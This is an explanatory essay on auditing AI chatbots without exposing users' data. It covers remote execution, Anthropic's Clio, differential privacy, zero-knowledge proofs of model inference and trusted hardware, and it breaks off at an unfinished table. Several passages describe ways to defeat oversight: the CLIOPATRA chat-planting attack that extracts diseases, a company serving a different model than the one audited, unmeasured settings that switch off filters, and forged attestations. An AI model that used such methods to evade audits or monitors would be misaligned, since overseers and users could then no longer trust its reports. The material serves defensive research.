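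The dispute between Anthropic and the department was about a rule, not an audit, but it shows why audits are needed. A ban in a contract does little unless somebody can find out whether officials obey it. A developer may see very little of what happens on a classified military network. An independent auditor with a security clearance could check, but would need records of what officials asked Claude to do, and those records would name the people the officials had looked up. The auditor could start with totals, such as how many Americans' records Claude had processed and under what legal authority, and ask for records of individual searches only if the totals looked wrong.

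## Answering an audit question without handing over the data

An auditor who asks only for totals still needs somebody to calculate them from individual records, and must then decide whether to believe the result. Structured transparency, proposed by Trask and colleagues, splits this problem into five parts: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance.

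Suppose older people complain that a company's chatbot won't answer their medical questions. The company knows its users' ages, and an auditor wants to find out whether the chatbot refuses medical questions from people over 65 more often than from younger people. The answer is only two percentages, but to produce them, a person or a program has to go through thousands of conversations about illness.

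### The five parts of structured transparency

Input privacy lets others process information without seeing it. An envelope gives a letter input privacy because the postal service can deliver the letter without reading it. In our audit, a program would count the refusals and the auditor would never see a chat.

The result can still reveal too much. If the auditor asks for refusal rates by illness, and only one person over 65 asked about a particular rare disease, a rate of 100% shows that the chatbot refused that person. Output privacy means that whoever receives the answer can't use it to infer the information behind it.

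The auditor also needs to know that the chats are genuine and complete, since the company could delete a hundred embarrassing refusals before the count. Checking this is called input verification, and a signature on a letter serves a similar purpose. Trask and colleagues point to voting systems in which the election authority publishes evidence that each voter can use to confirm their vote was counted. A similar system could let a user check that the audited file includes the chat in which the chatbot wouldn't discuss her heart pills.

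Output verification shows that the agreed program produced the reported figures. Without it, the company could run a different program, or report 6% when the answer was 9%. Auditors traditionally check by repeating the calculation themselves, but then they have to see the data. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can let auditors verify the result without seeing the data. A second auditor could then check the first one's result without reading the chats either, which is their answer to the recursive oversight problem.

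Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. The company's marketing department might later want to use the same system to find out which older users ask about arthritis. A contract could forbid this, and a technical lock could go further by blocking any new program until the company, the auditor and a patients' organisation had each supplied a key.

Not every project needs all five. Trask and colleagues think a scheme for analysing household energy use could probably skip both kinds of verification, because nobody involved would gain by falsifying the data. An audit needs both, because the audited company keeps the records and gains from a good result.

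### Running the auditor's program where the data is

Remote execution is a fairly simple way to put some of this into practice. The auditor sends a program to the data instead of taking a copy of the data away. For the question about older users, it might work like this:

1. The company makes a file of dummy data. It has the same columns as the real records, such as the user's age, the question and the chatbot's reply, but the contents are invented.
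2. The auditor writes a program that finds medical questions, recognises refusals and calculates the two rates. To test it, the auditor can add extra refusals for older users to the dummy file and see whether the program detects them.
3. The auditor sends the program to the company and explains what it does and what it will return.
4. The company reads the program and approves or rejects it.
5. The approved program runs on the real records, on a server where they already sit.
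6. The company checks that the result contains only the two rates, and releases it.

The company has to review both the program and the result carefully, because a percentage printed to 30 decimal places could carry somebody's phone number in its last digits. The auditor's difficulty is that real chats are messier than invented ones. The program might count "I can't recommend this clinic highly enough" as a refusal, and an auditor who never sees the chats may not notice. One remedy would be to let the auditor read a small sample of chats from users who have agreed to it.

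The non-profit OpenMined makes free software called PySyft for this kind of work. Beers and Toner (2025) describe two trials of its methods in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

The first involved the French video platform Dailymotion and the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand to combat extremist content online. In 2023 outside researchers asked whether Dailymotion's recommendation system disproportionately promoted sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion put data about its videos on a secure server, including their titles, tags and how strongly the system recommended them. It gave the researchers mock data to work with, then reviewed their code and let it run on the real data. The researchers found that the system did not disproportionately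 promote highly suggestive videos, and they never saw the underlying data. The arrangement also spared both sides a long legal review.

The researchers still had to trust Dailymotion to supply complete and genuine data. Platforms that expect a good result may also be more likely to agree to such a study.

In the second trial, both sides had material to keep private. The UK's AI Security Institute supplied biology questions and the code for putting them to a model, and Anthropic supplied the model. OpenMined placed all of it in a secure enclave, an isolated region of a computer chip. The enclave issued certificates showing that it had run only the code both sides had approved. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not copy the model. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

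In a real audit, keeping the questions secret would stop a developer from preparing its model for them, but in this trial the questions were public. The model was GPT-2, a small system from 2019 that anyone can download. Beers and Toner say auditing the largest models this way would take significant engineering work, though they believe researchers have solved the basic scientific problems.

Both sides in the second trial had to trust the chip, and the certificates did not show that the model in the enclave was the one a company's customers use. Beers and Toner say future versions could protect against swapped models and deleted logs. In every deployment they describe, the owner could also refuse any question. Beers and Toner therefore want laws requiring companies to accept important research. One American bill would have required social media companies to share data with researchers whose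 projects the National Science Foundation had approved.

Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security or trade secrets as conclusive excuses for keeping researchers out. That conclusion seems too strong for a test of GPT-2, but it is reasonable for simple questions about logs like Dailymotion's.

### Summaries of a million conversations

Remote execution suits an auditor who can write down the question in advance. Someone who wants to know what people use a chatbot for, or what has recently started to go wrong, needs a way to explore the data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for exploring conversations between Claude and its users.

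In Clio, an AI model first writes a short summary of each conversation and is instructed to leave out anything private. The system groups summaries with similar meanings and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then reads a sample of summaries from each group that is left and writes a title and description, again without private details. Another check removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see the remaining groups as a map of topics, which they can sort by features such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused.

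An auditor could use this map to find out which kinds of medical question Claude refuses most. It would be less useful for comparing older users with younger ones, because Clio groups conversations by topic.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the descriptions that analysts would see. They defined private information broadly enough to include details that could identify a business with 15 employees. This is encouraging, but Clio sorts 5,000 conversations into far fewer groups, and the strength of the evidence depends on the number of groups.

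Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so as an audit tool it can miss a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues say it can't prove that a behaviour never occurs.

Clio's privacy measures are optional. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio revealed many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Minimum group sizes might have hidden some of what the investigators needed, but leaving them out lets staff use Clio to find particular people.

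Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse Clio "in ways that interfere with privacy or civil liberties". They say Anthropic restricts access to Clio, limits how long it keeps data, works from summaries where possible and doesn't let Clio analyse conversations by location. Anthropic also doesn't ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups. These precautions are sensible, but Anthropic chose them and can change them.

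Outsiders have since used the system, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, three research institutions, Stanford, Oxford and METR, designed and ran their own studies of Claude's use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* and its 2026 appendix.

### When the rest of the group is fake

A minimum group size protects a person only if the other members of the group are real. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) exploited this weakness in their own copy of Clio. They mixed artificial medical chats with 1,000 real conversations from a public collection, and played an attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom and wanted to learn the target's disease. The attacker planted chats designed to be grouped with the target's chat and to make the group's published description reveal the disease. The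 planted chats can bring the group up to the minimum size even when the target is its only real user.

When the copy ran on Claude models, the most successful version of the attack identified the disease of 39 out of 100 targets, compared with 22 for an informed guess without Clio's output. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description revealed the disease, answered for 17 targets and was right every time. When the copy ran on another family of models, the cautious attacker answered for 65 targets and was almost always right.

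The attack became much harder as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked on about 2% of targets when the copy used Claude models. Those people had essentially no protection, since the attacker's answers about them were all correct. Clio's final privacy check didn't help. In a separate test, the checking model passed all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them its top privacy score.

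These results probably overstate the danger to an ordinary Claude user. The targets were artificial, and the minimum size in the copy of Clio counted only chats. The real Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so a real attacker would need more accounts. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

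Anthropic also commissioned an outside privacy audit for the 2026 pilot, and the testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who learns how a study will work and plants chats in advance. Both findings can be correct, because the two teams assumed different attackers.

Other companies have built similar systems. OpenAI's sorts conversations under fixed labels, which leave less room for stray details than free descriptions do, and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Microsoft analyses health conversations in much the same way as Clio, and Google has a system called ATLAS. Annamalai and colleagues think all three are vulnerable in principle but haven't attacked any of them.

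### Adding noise to the answer

Even accurate totals for large groups of real people can reveal information about one person. Suppose each user asks one medical question, and the company reports that the chatbot refused 180 of the 2,000 questions from people over 65. The auditor then asks for the same figure without Margaret Jones, and the company reports 179 out of 1,999. Both groups easily meet any sensible minimum size, but the auditor can tell that the chatbot refused Margaret's question.

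Differential privacy prevents this by adding measured random noise to each answer. It requires that, for every possible answer,

P(answer with Margaret's data) ≤ exp(ε) × P(answer without it)

and that the same holds with the two sides swapped. P stands for probability, and exp(ε) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy. At an ε of 0.5, exp(ε) is about 1.65, so Margaret's data can't make any answer more than 1.65 times as likely as it would otherwise be.

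For a count, the company can satisfy this rule by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. Margaret can change the number of refusals by one, so at an ε of 0.5 the scale is 1/0.5, or 2. The reported count is then off by 2 on average, and by more than 6 only about 5% of the time.

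The company would therefore usually report between 174 and 186 refusals. If the totals are already public, the auditor can calculate a rate between 8.7% and 9.3%, which is easily precise enough to distinguish it from a rate of 6% among younger people. But if the auditor asks only about Margaret, the true answer is 0 or 1, and the noise mostly hides it. An auditor who thought the two equally likely beforehand would now guess correctly about 61% of the time, only a little better than the 50% expected by chance.

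The more one person can change the count, the larger the noise has to be. If some users ask 40 medical questions each, the noise scale rises from 2 to 80. The company can avoid this by counting only one question per person, but it then loses some of the data.

#### Why the auditor can't ask without limit

Each answer reduces privacy. Under simple composition, the most cautious way of tracking this loss, the values of ε add up, so 100 releases at 0.5 each total 50. The mathematical limit on what the auditor can learn is then exp(50), or about 5 followed by 21 zeros, which is too large to restrict the auditor in practice.

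If the company adds fresh noise to each answer, the auditor can ask about Margaret 100 times and average the answers. The high and low errors largely cancel out, so the auditor can guess correctly about 96% of the time. The company could give the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats a question, but the auditor could disguise the repetition by splitting the group in two, asking for the count in each half and adding the counts, then doing it again with a different split.

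The company therefore needs a privacy budget, a total ε after which it stops answering. The more questions the auditor asks within that budget, the less accurate each answer will be. If the company splits a total of 0.5 evenly among 100 questions, each gets an ε of only 0.005 and the scale of the noise rises to 200, which would make a count of 180 refusals useless.

Someone also has to track a single budget across all the auditors, because two auditors with separate budgets could pool their answers. It is safer to agree on the budget before the audit begins, because otherwise a company could declare it exhausted just as the auditor reached an awkward question.

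Written summaries are harder to protect than counts. Tamkin and colleagues said Clio's detailed descriptions made a formal privacy guarantee difficult. A later system, URANIA, produces similar summaries with differential privacy, and Annamalai and colleagues also attacked URANIA. At an ε of 25, the share of the cautious attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. At an ε of 50, the total for our 100 counts, the share was between 58% and 100%. Annamalai and colleagues chose these high values for comparison with Clio and warn that neither value would normally give adequate protection.

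URANIA's summaries are also less useful than Clio's and miss topics that Clio would cover. URANIA's privacy guarantee protects each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who has discussed the same illness in 30 conversations.

### Whether private analysis leads to more surveillance

These techniques reduce what other people see in an audit. Yew and colleagues argue that the techniques can also encourage companies to collect and combine more data than before. They assume that the techniques work exactly as designed, so their argument doesn't depend on hackers or faulty mathematics.

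Yew and colleagues' main example is a 2018 deal in which Mastercard sold Google data that helped Google learn whether people who saw an advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Google said that encryption prevented each company from seeing identifying information about the other's customers. The researchers reply that such encryption makes deals like this possible, because without it, security worries and each company's wish to guard valuable data might have kept their records separate.

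The law may offer less protection when a company handles only encrypted or anonymous information, because most data protection rules, including purpose limitation, apply to personal data. The company can argue that many of its duties no longer apply. It can also train a model on users' phones and collect only the resulting changes to the model. Yew and colleagues warn that the law might then treat the users as responsible for processing their own data, which would make it harder to hold the company to account.

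Private analysis can also harm people whose data nobody collected. Differential privacy hides whether Margaret is in the data, but it is designed to preserve patterns among people like her. An insurer could learn from a differentially private report that people of a certain age and income often ask about memory loss, and raise premiums for everyone in that group. In a study of public attitudes that Yew and colleagues cite, one participant said, "If you're using my data, then there's no privacy."

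Some critics of AI monitoring go further and say that nobody should build even systems designed to protect privacy. They fear, as critics of Apple's photo scanning did, that governments that want to watch everyone will take over the system and easily remove its protections. Clio gives this argument some support, since Anthropic already runs it both with and without its minimum group sizes. It is also cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

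One reply is that an ordinary audit is even closer to surveillance. If an auditor holds copies of 20,000 medical chats, a government that obtains them can read them without removing any protections. Using remote execution or a noisy count to find out how a chatbot treats older people exposes far less than handing over the chats.

Yew and colleagues accept that the techniques can serve the public. They cite the Boston pay study and research on working conditions at 54 museums, both of which fixed their data and calculations in advance. They suggest building similar limits into other systems, so that software permits only certain calculations, or makes data unusable after a set time or number of uses. They also want the law to consider how a system affects people, whether or not it contains their personal data, and to set a higher standard of proof for companies that cite privacy as a reason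 for withholding information from a regulator.

These limits would make it harder to turn an audit into surveillance, particularly if no single organisation could remove them, but a government can still pass a law that compels every keyholder to cooperate. Trask and colleagues also concede that their methods can enforce a harmful flow of information as precisely as a useful one. A company could apply encryption and differential privacy throughout and still use what it learned to manipulate people. Flow governance therefore protects users only if somebody who represents them holds one of the keys.

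The strongest remaining part of the objection is that, although the auditor may see only two percentages, the company has to keep the medical chats used to calculate them, and its staff, a thief or a court can still reach those chats. A law that requires privacy-preserving audits should therefore also stop companies from keeping or combining records just because an auditor might one day ask about them.

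## Proving compliance with cryptography and trusted hardware

Outsiders need a way to verify that the model an auditor tested is the one now serving users, without seeing its weights or the users' chats. A company could switch its chatbot to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards the day after the audit report came out, and few users could tell from the replies. The enclave trial with GPT-2 did not solve this problem, because its certificates covered only the model inside the enclave.

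A company can prove compliance in two main ways. It can supply a mathematical proof about each reply, or it can run the model on a chip that reports which software it has loaded. Both methods require first establishing exactly which model the auditor tested.

### Fixing the model with a hash commitment

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 reduces a model with 32 billion weights to 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint or to work back from the fingerprint to the weights. A company can make a hash commitment by publishing its model's fingerprint when an audit begins, so that it can't later pretend the auditor tested some other model.

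Short or predictable records need extra protection. If a company published the fingerprint of the record "diabetic: yes", anyone could calculate the fingerprints of "diabetic: yes" and "diabetic: no" and see which matched. The company therefore adds a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keeps that number secret.

A company can also commit to a million chats at once by using a Merkle tree. It hashes each chat, hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. To show a user that her chat was in the collection, the company gives her about 20 fingerprints, enough to recalculate the final one. She learns nothing about the other 999,999 chats. The user from the previous section could confirm this way that the audited file included the chat in which the bot wouldn't discuss her heart pills.

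Someone still has to decide what the fingerprint covers. Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a badly specified fingerprint could match two models that behave quite differently, even if nobody has broken the hash function. This could happen if the company calculated the fingerprint before the server had finished converting the weights into the form it uses. The hidden instructions that a company adds to each chat also affect the replies, so they need a fingerprint too.

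### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A commitment fixes the model but doesn't show which model wrote a particular reply. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the weights. For our chatbot, the company might prove that the model with this fingerprint, given this question, produces this reply. The company makes the proof because only it has the weights. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the question, the reply and the proof can check it.

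In symbols, the company proves that it knows a secret *w* for which

C(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where C is the calculation that runs the model, *x* is the question, *y* is the reply and *w* is the weights, which must also match the published fingerprint. The company can keep chats secret in the same way by making them part of *w*. It could then prove that its filter blocked 9,912 of 10,000 committed requests without showing the auditor any of them.

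It may seem strange that anyone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. The trick is to test it at a random point. Suppose a company claims that two secret lists of 1,000 numbers are identical. It can treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial:

*a*₀ + *a*₁*z* + *a*₂*z*² + … + *a*₉₉₉*z*⁹⁹⁹

Two different polynomials of this kind can give the same value for at most 999 choices of *z*. If the checker picks *z* at random from 2 billion possibilities, two lists that differ anywhere will pass the check at most about once in 2 million attempts. Practical systems use far more possibilities, which makes the chance of a false match negligible.

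Running a neural network mostly involves additions and multiplications, and the proof system can look up the remaining functions in tables. It turns these steps into equations between polynomials, which the checker tests at random points. The company must commit to its numbers before it learns the points, or it could invent numbers that pass. In most modern systems the points come from a hash of the commitments, so the company can produce the proof on its own and anyone can check it years later. Random masking keeps the values at those points from revealing the company's secret data.

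A zero-knowledge proof can hide chats from the auditor, but it doesn't hide them from the company, which needs them to make the proof.

### Proofs about small models

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system for auditing a model's training as well as the finished model. The company first publishes commitments to its training data and final weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. It must use the data in an order set by public random numbers, because it could influence the model by choosing the order itself. An auditor can later send a program to answer a question about the data or the model. The company runs the program and returns the answer with another proof.

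In principle, this could help check part of our chatbot company's deletion promise. An auditor could plant chats containing unusual phrases and later ask whether any of those phrases were in the training data. If none were, the company could prove it without showing the auditor anything else.

But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked with two much smaller models: MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights at most, and a small film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took 26 to 328 seconds, depending on the model version and numerical precision. For the recommender, one example took 2 to 48 seconds. Checking a proof took about a hundredth of a second or less.

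The cost of an audit depended heavily on the question. Estimating how highly the recommender ranked a film, which could reveal whether a company was quietly suppressing it, cost $0.42 for accuracy to within five percentage points. Accuracy to within one point cost $10.59, because five times the precision takes 25 times as many samples. Searching 1,020 flower pictures for copies of someone's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved proving the recommender's training twice to see what difference a change would make.

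Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is only 0.07% of the average cost of auditing an S&P 500 company's accounts. The comparison is too generous, since that audit covers much more than an audit of a recommender trained on 900,000 film ratings.

ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether someone tampered with the data before the company committed to it. No one has come close to proving the full training of a leading language model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference (running a finished model), because training takes a long time and often involves random choices.

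Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, fitted existing proof tools into an ordinary audit procedure. In their example, a bank has to show an auditor that its approved model produced a customer's credit score. The bank gives the auditor a proof, the key for checking it, and fingerprints of the model and the approved input data.

The researchers tested models with between 110 and 3.5 million weights on a desktop computer. For the smallest model, a proof took about half a second to make and less than that to check. All the models with more than 400,000 weights took just under eight seconds, because the software padded each calculation to the same size. The smallest model produces a score in about five millionths of a second, so proving the score took roughly 100,000 times as long as calculating it. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend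 full proofs for occasional audits and methods that need less computation for continuous traffic.

They also describe a "deployment integrity gap", in which a dishonest company could keep making valid proofs about the audited model while serving a different one. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran differently on the road.

One way to close the gap is to require proofs about replies that users actually received. Each hour, the company could publish one fingerprint covering all its chats, and the auditor could then pick chats at random and ask for proofs about them. If the company had secretly sent 1% of requests to a cheaper model, 300 random checks would catch it about 95% of the time. The auditor wouldn't need to read the chats, but users would need a way to confirm that their own were included. Otherwise, the company could leave out any chats for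 which it couldn't produce a proof.

### The newest figures for language models

Proofs about large language models became much more practical during 2026. In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) described the burden of producing proofs as prohibitive, giving hundreds of seconds as an example. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also judged them impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

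By November, Solberg (2026) had proved the output of a model with 32 billion parameters in *Sable*. A request of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU) and cost 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites an earlier preprint that gave 150 seconds per token for a model a quarter of the size. That figure was for a single processor core, so some of the improvement comes from better hardware.

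At Solberg's prices, proofs for 3,000 test questions of that length would cost an auditor about $190, and one GPU would finish them in just over three days. That is little compared with the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a basic audit. But a company would need dozens of times its present computing power to prove every reply.

Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the calculation. He estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. His system therefore suits open-weight models, or an auditor the developer trusts. Each proof for a 4,096-token request is also about 135 megabytes, which is too large to attach to every chat.

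Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic had publicly committed to a prototype that would "sign" a model's outputs so people could trace them to particular weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which the model uses about 16 billion for each token. One GPU can process about 111 tokens a second in batches. By default, a proof covers only one new token, the one the model rates most likely after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice that chatbots often make among likely words, and it can't detect whether the company cut a reply short.

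*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a scheme closer to an ordinary audit. The auditor sets the test, and the company proves the result for a model whose weights it has cryptographically committed to. For 512 tokens, a proof took 15.7 seconds with a model of 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds with one of 13 billion. Committing to the largest model's weights took about half an hour more.

Some figures in this field are projections. *NanoZK* (2026) gives GPU times for a model the size of GPT-2, but states that these are extrapolated from smaller tests on ordinary processors. GPT-2 is also no longer a demanding target. Solberg reports that Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, proved a GPT-2 output in about 22 seconds without a GPU.

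### A provable copy or the model in use

The fast systems described above prove calculations in whole numbers, while most companies run their models on rounded decimals. The rounding can depend on the chip and how many other requests it is handling, so even an honest operator may not get exactly the same result twice. The model therefore has to be converted into a whole-number copy before anyone can prove its output.

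The whole-number copy behaves slightly differently from the original model. Solberg found that the two chose the same next token 86.3% of the time, although whole-number copies of two other models scored within two percentage points of their originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A proof describes what users receive only if the company serves them the copy. Doing so need not be slow, since Solberg's copy generated text as fast as a comparable 8-bit version for one user and at 79% of that version's speed for 32 users at once.

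Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that companies should prove the computation they already run rather than a copy of it. The copy's reply will sometimes differ from the real one, and then even an honest company cannot produce a proof. These failures also depend on the model's hidden calculations, so someone who collected enough of them could learn something the proofs were supposed to hide.

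Song proposes committing to the intermediate results of the normal calculation and checking random pieces of it, with an allowance for rounding. If half the work is wrong, 20 random checks would all miss the errors about once in a million attempts. Song uses 105 checks for each of three groups of tests because a cheating company could secretly retry until the random sample missed the errors.

Under the default settings, a company could skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the words, in every reply and still pass. Song argues that most realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, would affect more than half. An auditor could lower the threshold to 10%, but proofs would then take 6.6 times as long. Song's paper is a preprint by a single researcher, and its main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The paper does show how an auditor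 could accept less certainty to avoid changing the company's service.

### How a trusted execution environment works

Trusted hardware avoids most of the computation these proofs require, but people have to trust the company that made the chip. Normally, whoever operates a server can read everything on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates part of the machine, and the chip blocks other programs from reading or changing what is inside. Older TEEs protected only small, specially written programs. Newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can run ordinary software in them.

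The chip also encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips next to it. It creates the encryption key at startup and stores the key where no software can read it. An operator who inspects the memory sees only encrypted data, but can still observe which parts of the memory the program uses.

While the machine starts up, the chip records a hash of each program before running it. This is called measurement. The chip keeps a running value *R* and updates it for each new program:

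*R*new = H(*R*old, H(program))

H is the hash function. The final value depends on every program and the order in which they ran. If an engineer adds a program that copies chats to a disk, the value changes.

The measurement is useful to outsiders only if they know it came from a real chip. During production, the manufacturer therefore puts a unique secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for it. When an outsider asks what is running, the chip signs a report containing the measurement. This signed report is the attestation. The request includes a fresh random number, which the chip adds to the report so the company can't reuse an old report.

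Finally, the outsider checks the report. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match software that the outsider has approved, and the chip's built-in software must not be a version with known flaws. A user's app can run these checks automatically before it sends a chat, and a developer can do so before releasing the key that decrypts its model's weights. Somebody has to inspect the software before the outsider can approve it, which the next section discusses.

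According to Gloria Z, Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to offer AI services designed so that the companies can't read users' data. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can produce its own attestations and exchange encrypted data with the server's main processor. The largest models need several such chips, so the protection has to extend across all of them.

### Linking the audited model to the deployed one

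*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to let users verify that the model they are using is the one that was audited. If the model is too large for the test machine, a TEE first makes a compressed copy and signs a statement linking the copy's fingerprint to the original's.

During the audit, the developer sends its encrypted model to a TEE and the auditor sends encrypted questions. Neither can see the other's material. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The signed statement then goes into a public log.

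To put the model into service, the company loads it into another TEE, which calculates the model's fingerprint and stops if it doesn't match the one in the log. Each user gets a signed record linking the model, the question, the reply and the audit score. If the reply is harmful, the user can show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit, so the company can't blame an unapproved version.

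The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Amazon's servers. It answered 500 questions from each of three standard tests, at 1.84 tokens a second. An ordinary GPU ran the uncompressed model at 202 tokens a second. The paper reports that the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor. By the paper's prices, the TEE cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, so the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.

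Most of that overhead comes from using an ordinary processor and would disappear on a GPU with its own TEE. Schnabl and colleagues think the overhead could then be as low as five times. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite older studies of image classifiers that found overheads between 1.05 and 2.13 times.

Compression is the weakest part of the design. On a general knowledge test, the prototype answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Some of the difference came from a shorter limit on text length. If a company audits a compressed copy and serves the original, the signed statements show where the copy came from, but not that the two behave alike. A high-stakes audit should test the version that users get.

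### Filtering requests that nobody reads

Our chatbot company could use the same hardware to show that every request passes its weapons filter. The user's app encrypts the request so that only the TEE can open it. A program inside the TEE sends the request to the filter and passes it to the model only if the filter allows it. The developer releases the key to the model's weights only after checking that the TEE contains this program, so the usual copy of the model can't run without the filter. The program also counts allowed and blocked requests. An auditor can read the program, check the attestation and see the totals without seeing any chats.

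Gloria Z suggests sending flagged requests to another private AI system, which would decide what to do with them under its own published rules. A service could also check that a user is an adult without learning who the user is. An auditor might use attestation to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance, which could help in disputes like the one between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

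The company would still be searching everyone's messages, which was the main objection to Apple's photo scanning. Attestation makes it harder to widen the search secretly, because new filter rules would change the measurement. But outsiders would have to inspect the new rules to find out whether they targeted bomb makers or union organisers, and a company has good reason to keep its weapons rules secret from attackers. Users would then depend on an auditor to read the rules, though that auditor would not see their messages.

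The private system could also have a rule that sends names to the police. A TEE would carry out that rule as reliably as any other, so users' safety depends on which rules somebody has approved.

#### An accurate record and an obeyed rule

Companies that use these methods make declarations about their work, such as "Between 2 and 3 o'clock this server answered 40,000 requests with model A and filter 7." Gloria Z separates whether a declaration is accurate from whether the work it describes follows the policy.

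Suppose the company's filter was off for a week in March, which broke the rule. An accurate log would show the violation, while a log stating that the filter was on would be false but make the service appear to have followed the rule.

A proof or an attestation can show that a declaration is accurate, but somebody still has to compare the declaration with the policy to judge whether the work complied. The declaration must be detailed enough for that comparison. For example, a declaration that the server answered 40,000 requests may be accurate and still not show whether a filter the policy requires was on.

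Settings that the measurement misses are a common weakness. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized them in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI design. If one of those settings can turn off the filter, the chip will produce the same report whether the filter is on or off. The measurement also describes the machine only at startup, so an intruder who changes the software later may go undetected.

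A service can also follow its policy and still be unsafe. Suppose every request must pass through filter 7, which misses one weapons request in 20. An attestation can show that the filter ran every time, but finding out how well it works requires testing. An auditor would also want to know whether any machines are missing from the log, which the later section on data centres covers.

### What people still have to trust

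Every attestation depends on keys that a few chip makers control. Anyone who can use those keys can sign a report that software ran when it never did, even without having the chip. This may be acceptable to an auditor checking an American company that uses American chips. A Chinese auditor checking the same company would have more reason to worry that the US government had pressured the manufacturer.

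The company could repeat the audit on chips from several manufacturers, and each reader could rely on the result from the manufacturer they trusted. But Schnabl and colleagues note that every additional chip receives the model and the test questions, so a flaw in any chip could expose both.

The operator is harder to defend against than a distant hacker because it usually has the machine in its own building. Locked cages and cameras can stop an employee from tampering with a chip, but they are little use if the operator orders the tampering. Researchers have published many attacks on commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs), including some that exposed the data inside. Chip makers can fix many of these flaws, so an auditor has to keep checking that the operator has installed the latest fixes.

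Even a perfect TEE leaves some information visible from outside. Encryption hides the words of a chat, but a network operator may still see who connected, when, and how much data they sent. If the service takes an extra second to review flagged requests, someone watching the traffic could work out which users the filter had flagged. The company can add delays to make all requests look similar, but this slows the service for everyone.

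Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in chip makers, but people still have to trust the mathematics and the software. FlashProve's designers used a computer to check the proof that their method is sound, but according to Solberg they have only tested the programs that carry it out. Some older methods also depend on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk for their bank because its proofs matter for only five to ten years.

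For now, it would be sensible to run the whole service in trusted execution environments (TEEs) and ask for mathematical proofs of a small random sample of replies. The TEEs would hide the chats from the company's staff, and the proofs could reveal a switched model even if a chip's report was false. The proof software would have to run inside the TEE, since taking chats out would expose them. This combination is still some way from ordinary use.

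| | Zero-knowledge proofs | Trusted execution environments |
|---|---|---|
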